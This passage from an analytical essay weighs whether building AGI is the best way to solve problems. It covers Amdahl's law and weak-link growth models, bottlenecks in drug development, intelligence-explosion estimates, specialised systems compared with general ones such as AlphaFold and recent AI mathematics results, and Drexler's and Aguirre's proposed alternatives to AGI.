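The same arithmetic applies to time. Suppose that 80 per cent of a project is thinking, which AI does 100 times faster, and 20 per cent is waiting for experiments, which AI does not speed up. A project that used to take 100 weeks now takes 20.8, which is only 4.8 times faster. Even if the thinking were instant, the project would be just five times faster. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about computers with many processors.

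Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones extended the idea to whole economies in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). They modelled output as the result of many tasks, some of which machines can do and some of which only people can. The effect of automating some tasks depends on how well more of one task can make up for less of another. A common way to write this is

*Y* = (Σ *w* · *X*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

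where *X* is the amount of each task that gets done, *w* is its weight, and *ρ* measures how easily tasks can replace one another. If tasks with 80 per cent of the weight increase a hundredfold and the rest stay the same, the increase in output could be almost anything.

| How tasks combine | *ρ* | Output multiplies by |
|---|---|---|
| Either can replace the other, like two brands of petrol | 1 | 80.2 |
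| Partly replaceable | 0 | 39.8 |
| Poorly replaceable | −1 | 4.8 |
| Useless without each other, like left and right shoes | −∞ | 1 |

Setting *ρ* to −1 gives exactly the same answer as the project with the slow experiments. Aghion, Jones and Jones thought that tasks are generally hard to replace. Growth then depends on the tasks that are essential and hard to improve, which economists call weak links, rather than on what an economy does well. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones used software as an example. If software makes up 2 per cent of the economy and AI provides unlimited amounts of it for free, weak links elsewhere limit the gain in output to about 2 per cent.

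Weak links limit the gain less if people can move to them. Suppose a project has 100 workers and AI takes over the work of the 80 who do the thinking. If all 80 join the other 20, and the remaining work goes five times faster with five times as many people, the project runs about 21 times faster instead of 4.8. That might happen in building work or nursing, but it won't where the slow step is waiting for mice to age.

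Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, coined the word "thinkism" in 2008 for the belief that enough intelligence can solve a problem without this kind of waiting. He argued that no machine, however smart, could cure cancer or extend human life just by thinking, because researchers don't yet know enough about cells and have to do experiments to find out. Kelly was arguing against people who expected a near-instant singularity. Even if he is right, more intelligence could still add a lot, since someone has to choose the experiments and interpret the results.

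### Returns to intelligence in biology

Amodei agrees with much of this. He calls the idea that AI would transform the world within days false, and says that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". His comparison is with an air force, which gains little from more pilots once it has run out of planes. He wants people to ask the same question about intelligence, namely how much being smarter helps with a particular task and how soon. Amodei lists five things that could hold a very intelligent system back:

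- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals develop at their own pace, and scientists often have to do experiments one after another.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and a superintelligence might do little better, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, so even a vastly better forecaster could see only slightly further ahead.
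- **People.** Laws, habits and governments have held back technologies that work, such as nuclear power and even lifts.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

He thinks the first three limit biology, and the fourth does too once a treatment reaches clinical trials. He is optimistic because he believes more than half of all progress in biology comes from major discoveries, usually new tools for measuring or altering living things, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He estimates that biologists make about one of these discoveries a year. If powerful AI made them ten times as often, the world would get 50 to 100 in 5 to 10 years.

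The crucial step is the tenfold increase, and Amodei gives several reasons to believe in it. The same few researchers often make these discoveries, so skill seems to matter more than luck or long experiments. Many discoveries could have come years earlier. They often came from small projects that nobody expected much from, so money doesn't seem to be the limit either. Most don't depend on one another, so many AI researchers could pursue them at the same time.

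CRISPR is Amodei's main example of a discovery that could have come sooner. He says scientists had known about this part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s and took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. But in 1987 they had only noticed odd repeated sequences in bacterial DNA. They couldn't recognise these as part of an immune system until they had enough virus genomes to compare them with, which they had by about 2005. Experiments confirmed the idea in 2007, and gene editing followed in 2012. For most of those 25 years the field lacked data as well as insight, so the example supports Amodei's list of limits at least as well as it supports his forecast. The fact that some scientists make several great discoveries is ambiguous evidence too, because a scientist who has made one tends to get the best students and equipment, which makes a second easier.

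Amodei is very sceptical that anyone could fit 100 years of progress into one year, though he is open to fitting 1,000 years into 5 or 10. These views are compatible. If a cure takes five year-long experiments, each designed from the results of the last, nobody can have it in less than five years, but a thousand teams could develop a thousand different cures in that time. Abundant intelligence would therefore increase the number of cures much more than it would shorten the wait for the first one.

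### Redesigning the slow steps

A bottleneck limits the gain only while it stays the same. In the project that runs 4.8 times faster, halving the time for experiments would raise the speedup to 9.3 times. Amodei expects intelligence to overcome most of the limits on his list over time, for example by developing a cell-culture test to replace one in live animals, but he makes an exception for physical laws.

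Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so researchers need many patients to tell whether it is worth taking. The number of patients needed falls with the square of the effect size, so a drug that works twice as well needs a trial only about a quarter as large. He notes that regulators approved the mRNA Covid vaccines in nine months, and thinks they arguably should have done it in two.

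The vaccines also illustrate the bottleneck. Moderna settled its vaccine's design within days after the virus's genetic sequence was published in January 2020, but trials and manufacturing took up nearly all the rest of the year, so a faster designer would have saved almost no time. Testing was fast partly because governments paid for factories in advance, and partly because so many people were catching the disease that researchers could quickly compare the two groups in a trial. A treatment for a rare disease, or for ageing, would have neither advantage.

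In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that a drug typically takes 7 to 8 years to go through the regulatory process in America or Europe. He warns that the number of AI-designed drugs will overwhelm this process unless regulators change it. He wants them to start setting standards now for accepting AI predictions in place of some experiments. AI might predict whether a drug is toxic, which would avoid tests on several species of animal. It might narrow down the doses that a trial has to compare, or model how patients would have fared without the drug, so that researchers could recruit fewer of them. Researchers could also look for early signs that reliably predict a later outcome, instead of waiting years for the outcome.

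These are sensible proposals, but somebody has to check the predictions against the results of ordinary trials, and for a slow disease that alone could take years. The predictions would also be least trustworthy for completely new kinds of treatment, which are what Amodei most hopes for.

Others think Amodei concedes too much. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion of the essay on the online forum LessWrong, one reader objected that he seems to assume AI will stop at roughly the level of the best people, only more numerous and faster. The reader asked how anyone could be confident that a bottleneck can't be sped up or avoided once it has received many times more thought than civilisation has ever given any topic. Another reader suggested that humanlike robots could make experiments at least ten times faster than when people carry them out. That is plausible for the handling,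 but robots would still have to wait as long as people do for bacteria to grow.

The leverage argument for building the solver first, instead of improving clinical trials directly, needs some reason to think that the solver will remove the bottleneck, and soon. It isn't enough that nobody can prove a slow step is permanent. Many of the changes Amodei recommends to regulators don't need AGI, just as the Covid vaccines didn't.

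### A drug in its final trial

Rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is the best available test of how much time AI saves in medicine. The disease scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the enzyme the drug blocks and to design the molecule. By early 2021, about 18 months after it began searching for a target, the company had a candidate it could prepare for trials. Reaching that point usually takes several years.

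In a trial of 71 patients, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, patients on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more after twelve weeks, while those on a placebo lost about 20. The result was encouraging, but the trial was small and short. Insilico announced that it had given the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the last and largest stage before approval, on 9 September 2026. The company calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if everything goes well.

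The whole process will then have taken about ten years, most of it after the year and a half spent finding the molecule with AI. If Insilico's software had found it in an afternoon, patients would get the drug about 18 months earlier. Faster discovery can still be very valuable, because a company that finds candidates cheaply can test more of them.

Rentosertib is good evidence of what happens when AI speeds up discovery alone, but weak evidence about a system that could improve every stage. Insilico designed it with specialised software far weaker than today's models. A general solver might have found a drug so effective that a small trial would be enough, as Amodei hopes.

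### Slow adoption

A solution also has to reach the people who need it. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for gradual change in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the much slower change in how people and organisations work. Electricity is a favourite example. Factory owners gained little when they replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came decades later, after they rebuilt their factories with a small motor on each machine.

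Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) accept that AI could change almost everything, as electricity did, but they doubt it will happen as fast as people like Amodei expect. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they explain that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. Amodei replies, in effect, that medicine is different because patients generally get new treatments once regulators have approved them. He has a point about rich countries, but polio vaccines have existed since 1955, and health workers are still trying to reach the last children who need them.

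Software development offers a test, because adoption has gone furthest there. Clark says that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years. But in a note from September 2026, Narayanan observed that many companies now have AI write essentially all their code, and that this has neither made software engineers obsolete nor caused an explosion of output. Companies release software moderately faster, and it remains unclear how much better off their users are. This is what weak links would produce, because once writing code takes little time, the slow parts are deciding what to build, checking that it works and maintaining it.

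### AI that improves AI

AI research might avoid most of these limits. Its experiments run on computers, so it needs no mice, patients or planning permission, and a company can use an improved model as soon as it has one. If AI could take over this research, it might start Good's loop, which people in the field call recursive self-improvement.

Good's word "unquestionably" was too strong, because machines can help design their successors without causing an intelligence explosion. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy compares designing machines to playing chess, where extra computing power brings smaller and smaller improvements. If each gain in intelligence depends only on the logarithm of the intelligence already achieved, intelligence will grow barely faster than linearly.

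*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes the most careful recent case that this could happen. The co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist and Clark. They define an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They focus on software because new chips take years to design and manufacture.

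Chan and colleagues first estimate how many researchers AI could replace. OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens, or short pieces of text, a day. In one set of research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens while doing work that would take a person up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI's daily output would equal 20 million researcher-days of work. Chan and colleagues allow for this estimate to be ten times too high or too low, and they assume that expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as today's AI. Even the low end, 2 million, is far more than the thousands of people who now do this work at the leading companies.

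Whether so many researchers would cause an explosion depends on a race between two effects. More research labour produces better AI, which amounts to still more labour. But new ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Chan and colleagues represent the quality of AI software by *A*, the benefit of extra labour by *λ*, and the rate at which ideas get harder to find by *β*. Once AI does all the research, and provided that nothing else gets in the way, they find that

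growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*^(*λ* − *β*)

Growth speeds up as software improves if *λ* is greater than *β*, and slows down if *λ* is smaller. An explosion therefore requires the ratio *λ*/*β*, called *r*, to be greater than 1.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated *r* from the history of three areas of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Their estimates averaged 1.40 for *λ* and 1.01 for *β*. With those figures, each doubling of software quality takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. The first would take about four and a half months at the current pace. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, AI would be progressing ten times as fast as today.

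The result is very sensitive to *r*. If *λ* is instead 0.8 and *β* is 1, *r* is 0.8. Each doubling then takes 15 per cent longer than the last, and nine of them take more than six years. This is consistent with the data, because the 90 per cent range for two of the three areas extends below 0.8. Chan and colleagues add that companies were also buying much more computing power during the period the historical figures cover. Some of the progress credited to research may have come from the extra computers, which would make the true value of *r* lower. But most estimates leave out improvements that companies make after a model's main training, and including them would raise *r*.

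A shortage of computing power alone could stop the process. Researchers have to test their ideas, and nobody knows whether those tests must grow in proportion to the largest models. If they must, the limited data suggest that software alone can't cause an explosion. Training a leading model can also take three months or more, and Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this delay matters a great deal. Growth can become infinite at a definite date, as some economists' models predict, only if the time needed to produce each new generation of AI shrinks rapidly towards zero. Growth could still be faster than exponential without becoming infinite.

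*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies the weak-link model of Aghion, Jones and Jones to AI research and separates two kinds of improvement that other models combine. Greater efficiency lets the same computers do more of the research tasks that AI can already perform, while greater capability lets AI perform new ones. The tasks that only people can do eventually limit the gains from efficiency alone, however many automated researchers there are, so an intelligence explosion needs growing capability as well.

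In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the novelist and futurist Ramez Naam (2026) calculated from current data that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He still expects AI to improve very fast, and he admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it. His conclusion contradicts Chan and colleagues' central estimates for fully automated research, but he and they agree that outsiders need better data, most of which only the companies have.

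### Signs of acceleration

Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Narayanan thinks people have read far too much into this increase. He argues that delegating a task doesn't fully automate it, that automating every task doesn't automate the whole process, and that automating the process needn't speed up progress. He expects people to keep the work that falls between the tasks, which is hard to specify but essential. He also welcomes this bottleneck because it gives people a chance to oversee the systems.

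Google DeepMind's experience seemed to support him. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, published by Decrypt in October, reported that the laboratory had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The laboratory's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and it attributed one model's unusually high score to more computing power and investment. But The News International reported in November that Kavukcuoglu, who took over from Hassabis as head of the laboratory in August, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. The October findings deserve more weight than a remark in an interview because they came from measurements, though they describe a slightly earlier period.

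Steady progress so far is only weak evidence that no explosion is coming. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times faster. At 50 per cent it would go twice as fast, at 90 per cent ten times, and at 99 per cent a hundred times. Almost all of the acceleration would come at the end, so a laboratory that had automated a quarter of its research would see little difference whether or not an explosion was on the way. The eventual speed-up depends on whether Narayanan is right that some of the work will always need people, and if so how much. If people still had to do 10 per cent of it, research could go at most ten times faster, which would still be extraordinary.

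Some forecasters expect the residue to disappear soon. In the *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, every forecaster now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. They also give AI a 35 to 65 per cent chance of beating top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, which is a narrow basis for such a large change of mind.

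Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, said in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that he expects superintelligence by 2030. Yet he has argued for a year and a half that models lack basic abilities to learn, and that this makes them less productive at real jobs.

An intelligence explosion would matter less to the leverage argument than to most debates about AI. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the economics writer Noah Smith doubts that it is the right thing to argue about even when the subject is safety. For curing diseases, its main effect would be to raise *k*, the factor by which thinking gets cheaper, and beyond a certain point a higher *k* saves very little. Similarly, in a footnote to *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei expected AI to help build better AI but thought the effect on the rest of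 science would be smaller than people imagine, because factors other than intelligence would limit it. Those who disagree with him have to argue that a much more intelligent system would also shorten the slow steps, for example by building a reliable simulation of a patient, though nobody has yet built one of even a single human cell.

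## One general system or many specialised ones

The fourth premise is that building one general system is a better way to solve problems than building many specialised ones. Someone who accepts the leverage argument could still prefer to spend the money on a hundred systems like AlphaFold. Which is better depends on what each kind of system costs, how far people can trust it, and which problems it can solve.

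### The case for one system

A company that trains a general model pays for most of the training once, however many fields its customers work in. Suppose, with invented figures, that each specialised system costs 20 to build, while a general one costs 1,000 plus 2 for each field it is adapted to. The general system is cheaper if it serves 56 fields or more. It can also serve fields too small to justify the cost of a specialised system. Nobody would develop an AI just to write Ebola reports for one regional health office, but the office can use Claude because Anthropic had already trained it for other uses.

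Learning in one field may also help in another. In 2023, Microsoft researchers tested GPT-4, an OpenAI model without special medical training, on questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. With carefully designed prompts it got 90.2 per cent right, against 86.5 per cent for Med-PaLM 2, which Google had adapted for medicine. The comparison doesn't show how much breadth helped, because Med-PaLM 2 also started as a general model and the two differed in other ways. Breadth can also come at the expense of quality. In 2022 DeepMind trained a single network, Gato, on 604 tasks that ranged from captioning pictures to stacking blocks with a robot arm. It reached at least half the expert score on about 450 of them and fell short of that on the rest.

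A single system could also make the connections between distant fields that Hassabis hopes for. A hundred fields form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Nobody could build a specialised system for every combination that might matter, but a general model has at least been trained on text about all the fields.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), gave the best-known argument from history for general methods in his short 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers kept building their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. This helped at first, but progress then slowed, and simpler methods that could use more computing power overtook these programs. The simpler method was massive search in chess, and search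 combined with learning from self-play in Go. In speech recognition, statistical learning beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

Sutton was writing about methods, though, and a general method can produce a specialised system. DeepMind used one algorithm, AlphaZero, to learn chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but trained a separate network for each game. Someone could agree with Sutton's essay and still want many narrow systems, all trained in much the same way. The case for a single system also depends on large savings from shared training or large benefits from transfer.

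### The case for specialised systems

Specialised systems can need very little computing power. DeepMind trained the 2020 version of AlphaFold on the equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics chips for a few weeks, a tiny fraction of what a leading language model needs. Its weather model, GenCast, produces a 15-day forecast in eight minutes on one chip, and in DeepMind's tests it was more accurate than the leading conventional system on 97 per cent of 1,320 measures. A general model asked to forecast next week's weather would get the best result by running GenCast.

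Goldfeder and colleagues compare AI systems with organisms and firms. An organism that can live in many environments never has the ideal combination of traits for any one of them, and a firm that falls below its market's standard will disappear. They expect similar pressure to favour AI systems that concentrate on fewer tasks. But rats, crows and people have done well as generalists, and markets don't always reward the specialist. Offices bought machines that only did word processing, then replaced them with personal computers that could also do the accounts.

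The argument from testing is more persuasive. To be 95 per cent sure that a system fails on fewer than one in a hundred tasks of a particular kind, testers need about 300 trials in a row without a failure. For a general model that performs 10,000 kinds of task, they need about three million trials, and its users will soon think of tasks that nobody tested. The user of a specialised system also knows what kind of answer to expect, and often how to check it.

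Narrow systems are also easier to control. AlphaFold takes in a sequence and gives back the positions of atoms, so its developers needn't worry that it will send an email or delete a database. But narrow systems can still be dangerous. In 2022, researchers at the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that they had changed drug-design software to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. In under six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX and others that the researchers predicted would be more toxic.

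### What AlphaFold changed

AlphaFold is the strongest example in favour of specialised systems. The 2020 version, AlphaFold 2, predicts a protein's structure from its sequence. It first searches databases for related sequences in other species. If two positions tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch when the protein folds, because a change to one requires a matching change to the other. A neural network uses such clues to estimate how each pair of positions is arranged. It then places the atoms and repeats the process several times to refine the result. It gives a confidence score for every part of the structure.

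In 2020 DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP, a competition to predict protein structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. Its median score was 92.4 out of 100, and the organisers regard a score of about 90 as comparable with experimental results.

AlphaFold depended as much on the roughly 150,000 known protein structures as on its network. Hassabis told Manyika that they were "just about enough data". The managers of the public database that holds the structures have estimated that replacing one would cost about $100,000, which puts the cost of replacing the training set at about $15 billion. Few fields have a comparable collection, and a hundred specialised systems like AlphaFold would need a hundred of them. The shortage of data therefore favours a general system if it can manage with less data in each field. If it can't, somebody has to do the laboratory work first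 with either kind of system.

About 200 million of AlphaFold's predicted protein structures are free online, so a biologist can look up in seconds a structure that might once have taken a doctoral student years to work out. The predictions vary in quality. When DeepMind first published structures for human proteins in 2021, AlphaFold's predictions were high-confidence for only 58 per cent of the amino acids, partly because many stretches of protein have no fixed shape.

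For drug discovery, the main gain from AlphaFold is that chemists can look for molecules that fit a new target without waiting for someone to measure its structure. A team in the United States tested this in a 2024 paper in *Science*. They used AlphaFold's predicted structures of two brain receptors to screen hundreds of millions of molecules by computer, then made the most promising ones and tested them in the laboratory. About the same share worked as when the team had used measured structures.

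AlphaFold removed one bottleneck, but drug programmes mostly fail at later stages. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials never reach the market, usually because they don't help patients enough or because they harm them. Researchers can't tell from a protein's shape whether blocking it will treat the disease, or what else the drug will do in the body. In January 2025 Hassabis hoped that Isomorphic Labs, which he founded to build on AlphaFold, would have drugs in trials by the end of that year, but the company missed that date.

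### Whether AlphaFold is evidence for AGI

AlphaFold is also the achievement Google DeepMind cites most often to defend its general programme. Hassabis calls it a "proof point", treating it as a proof of concept. It showed that a learning system could solve a hard scientific problem, so people could take the second step of the plan seriously before anyone had finished the first.

This is a fair defence of the second premise, but it is barely relevant to the fourth. An observation supports a theory only if the observation is more likely when the theory is true than when it is false. DeepMind would have been about as likely to succeed with AlphaFold if specialised systems were the better route, or even if AGI were impossible.

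The laboratory's better argument is that its ideas moved between fields. The team brought an approach to search from Go, and AlphaFold 2 also relied on attention, a technique that Google researchers had made famous in their work on translation. Its successor, AlphaFold 3, uses less protein-specific machinery and handles more kinds of molecule, as Sutton might have predicted. But engineers carried these ideas across. AlphaFold itself learned nothing from the program that plays Go, so it mainly demonstrates the value of a laboratory that works across fields.

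### Mathematics as a test

Mathematics allows a fairer comparison, because specialised and general systems have attempted the same kind of problem and people can check the answers. The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, sets six problems worth seven points each.

In July 2024, Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems on the six problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof combined a language model with the learning method behind AlphaZero and wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. AlphaGeometry 2 used a language model to suggest extra lines and points for a diagram, and a symbolic program to deduce what followed from adding them. After people translated the problems into formal language by hand, the two systems solved four of the six and scored 28 points, one short of a gold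 medal. AlphaGeometry 2 solved its problem in 19 seconds, but AlphaProof took up to three days on some of its problems, while students get two sessions of four and a half hours.

A year later, Deep Think, a version of Google's general model Gemini, solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. According to the laboratory's announcement, it read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the students' time limit. Hassabis, however, told Manyika that it first converted the problems into a formal language, which is closer to how AlphaProof worked. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, Deep Think had extra training on mathematical reasoning, a collection of good solutions and some general hints about Olympiad problems, all provided by Google DeepMind.

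OpenAI also reported 35 points, from what it called a "general-purpose reasoning model". The Decoder quoted Alexander Wei, who worked on the model, as saying the result didn't come from a "narrow, task-specific methodology". So at this level general models overtook specialised ones within a year, although by then both companies also had better techniques and more computing power.

| Date | System | Built for | What people contributed | Result |
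|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Mathematics | Translated the problems into formal language | 28 of 42 points |
| July 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | General use, with extra training in mathematics | Selected solutions and general hints | 35 of 42 points |
| September 2026 | Unreleased OpenAI model | General use, according to OpenAI | Chose the problem and set up thousands of agents | Navier–Stokes solved |
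| October 2026 | Unreleased OpenAI model | General use, according to OpenAI | For most results, one prompt | Solutions or progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems |
| November 2026 | Claude | General use | Months of guidance from an expert | Riemann hypothesis proved |

The next test was research, where nobody knows the answer in advance. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI announced that an internal system had proved that a fluid flow described by the Navier–Stokes equations can develop a singularity in a finite time. Shepherd (2026) summarises the method in *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI*. The successful group of roughly 10,000 agents, or copies of the model working at the same time, took 88 hours, which is about a century of work for a single agent. Groups of agents tried different versions of the problem, and OpenAI's coding tool Codex collected insights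 from one group for others to use.

People had also pointed the agents in a promising direction. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI as saying that it launched the effort after hearing rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had by then spent almost a year on related problems with help from Claude and Codex. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on their Codex sessions. He says the company didn't answer that question, but told him that the model did not look up user data. Even if the model was not trained on those sessions, the rumour was a useful hint that the problems could be solved.

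### Hundreds of results from single prompts

OpenAI's release on 6 October involved much less direction. It comprised 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems the company had given the model. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reported that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* said that a result used, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive subscription.

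In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed the release in its first days. The model had fully solved about 230 of the 372 problems in the release (63 per cent) and settled special cases of another 27 per cent. The full solutions covered 6 per cent of all the problems it had attempted. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics. Only 78 of the results were counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find by trying many cases. Most of the others were general proofs.

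One of the results shows what a broad system can do within mathematics. Mathematicians had long wondered whether an algorithm could decide if any given equation of a certain kind has a solution in fractions. The model's proof depends on two new results in number theory from the same release, which a specialist in the theory of algorithms would have had to wait for someone else to prove.

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, criticised OpenAI for disclosing so little. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (Marcus, 2026), he wrote that the system could be a step towards AGI, or just a clever use of Lean and synthetic data "with no generality whatsoever". He also complained that nobody knew the failure rate. Outsiders can work that out, because OpenAI published the number of problems it had tried, but he is right that the company has disclosed little.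 It hasn't explained how it trained the model, and it published the prompts for only ten of the proofs. OpenAI says it is working to release the model, and outsiders will then be able to test it on other subjects.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A formula gives roughly how many primes there are below any number *x*, and the hypothesis limits how far the true count can stray from that estimate. In its October release, OpenAI had proved that the error is at most about *x*^(7/8). The full hypothesis would lower that limit to about *x*^(1/2). For the primes below 10^24, the limit would fall from about 10^21 to about 10^12.

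On 20 November Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof that he had found with Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that versions in ordinary language had run to more than 250,000 pages.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement in which Alpöge described how he and Claude had divided the work. He had the idea of combining two arguments that worked in a simplified setting, and he found the corresponding situation in the real problem. From there, he wrote, "Claude began to leave me in awe", and it far outpaced him near the end. His timeline starts with one of OpenAI's results from 6 October and ends on 16 November with a more general version of the hypothesis.

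The hardest problem therefore took more human direction than most of the October results. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* noted that, unlike other recent results from AI, this one seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding it. *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026), a number theorist's blog post, suggests that Alpöge's success came partly from skill with AI and partly from better models and more computing power. Nobody has published the experiment that would settle how much each contributed, which would be to give Claude the same problem and resources without Alpöge.

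A specialised tool was also essential. When Alpöge sketched the argument in words, one expert told Quanta Magazine that it read as if an insane person had written it, and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026), in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, certified the proof a day after its release. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent programs confirmed that it proved exactly the right statement, and several separately written checkers then checked the proof itself. These programs only check proofs, and two of the checkers have been mathematically proved unable to accept a false one, a guarantee nobody could offer for Claude.

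This suggests a division of labour in which a general system searches for an answer and a narrow one checks it, which neither side of the argument quite describes. It works wherever someone can build the checker. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about superintelligence, thinks the methods behind the proof should generalise to "anything you can definitely test" (quoted in Mowshowitz). He adds that people can no longer suspect that the famous problems AI solves just happened to be easy for it, because they had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the problem to watch.

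Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, raises the opposite possibility, that this kind of intelligence doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. In that case, models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Claude's protein designs and Ebola reports are evidence against the extreme version of this worry, but neither task is anywhere near as hard as the Riemann hypothesis.

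The October results have also not yet brought practical benefits. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of them, though he expects some once people understand the new ideas or leave that work to AI too.

The fourth premise looks right for mathematics. In sixteen months, general models have moved from school contests to the most famous open problem in the subject, using ideas from many of its branches. It is less clear that the premise holds for weather or protein structure, where the data are measurements rather than text and cheap specialised systems already work very well.

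### Alternatives to AGI

Several researchers have proposed ways to keep most of the promised benefits without building AGI. Some want to avoid a single system, while others would accept a very broad one if it couldn't act on its own.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, made the fullest case for many specialised systems in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that people could automate AI research one task at a time, producing a growing collection of services. Each would have a limited job, budget and deadline. One might design a bridge, deliver the drawings and stop. Another might develop new services when customers needed them. Together, like a society of human specialists, they could eventually do anything AGI could do, but no single service would have general abilities or long-term goals of its own.

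Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, replied the same year that hard tasks often don't divide neatly. A chief executive can't split the job of running a company among experts who each understand only one part, because the decisions affect one another. The essayist Gwern Branwen had argued in 2016 that systems able to act would beat systems that only advise, because they can gather the information they need and learn from the results, and customers don't have to wait for, or pay, a person to carry out the advice.

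Events since then have partly matched Drexler's expectations. He expected companies to assemble general ability from narrow services. Instead, they trained broad models first, and customers now use those models for narrow services. But OpenAI's usual procedure in October, with one problem, one prompt and about three hours of computing, looks a lot like a service with a limited task and limited resources.

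Drexler's plan would keep nearly everything on the companies' lists, from drug design to software, but it might miss discoveries that combine knowledge from different services. Alpöge's proof, for example, adapts an argument from one part of number theory using tools from another. Someone who had assigned those parts to separate services beforehand might never have brought them together. Progress would also be slower if people had to approve every handover between services.

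Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on risks from AI. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he interprets AGI as autonomous general intelligence and argues that the danger lies in combining high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system with only one or two of these can remain a tool. AlphaFold is extremely capable but narrow, and it does nothing until someone gives it a protein sequence. A self-driving car drives autonomously but does nothing else. Aguirre believes such tools can deliver most of what people hope to get from AGI, including new medicines.

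He wants governments to enforce this by legally limiting the computing power used to train any one system, initially to 10^27 operations, and by imposing strict liability on developers who combine all three properties. Critics reply that the limit would weaken over time as methods improve. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power language models need for a given ability halves roughly every eight months. At that rate, after two years a system trained within the limit could do what once took eight times as much computing power. Autonomy is also easy to add. In 2023 hobbyists turned GPT-4 into a crude agent with a short program that kept feeding its answers back to it as new instructions.

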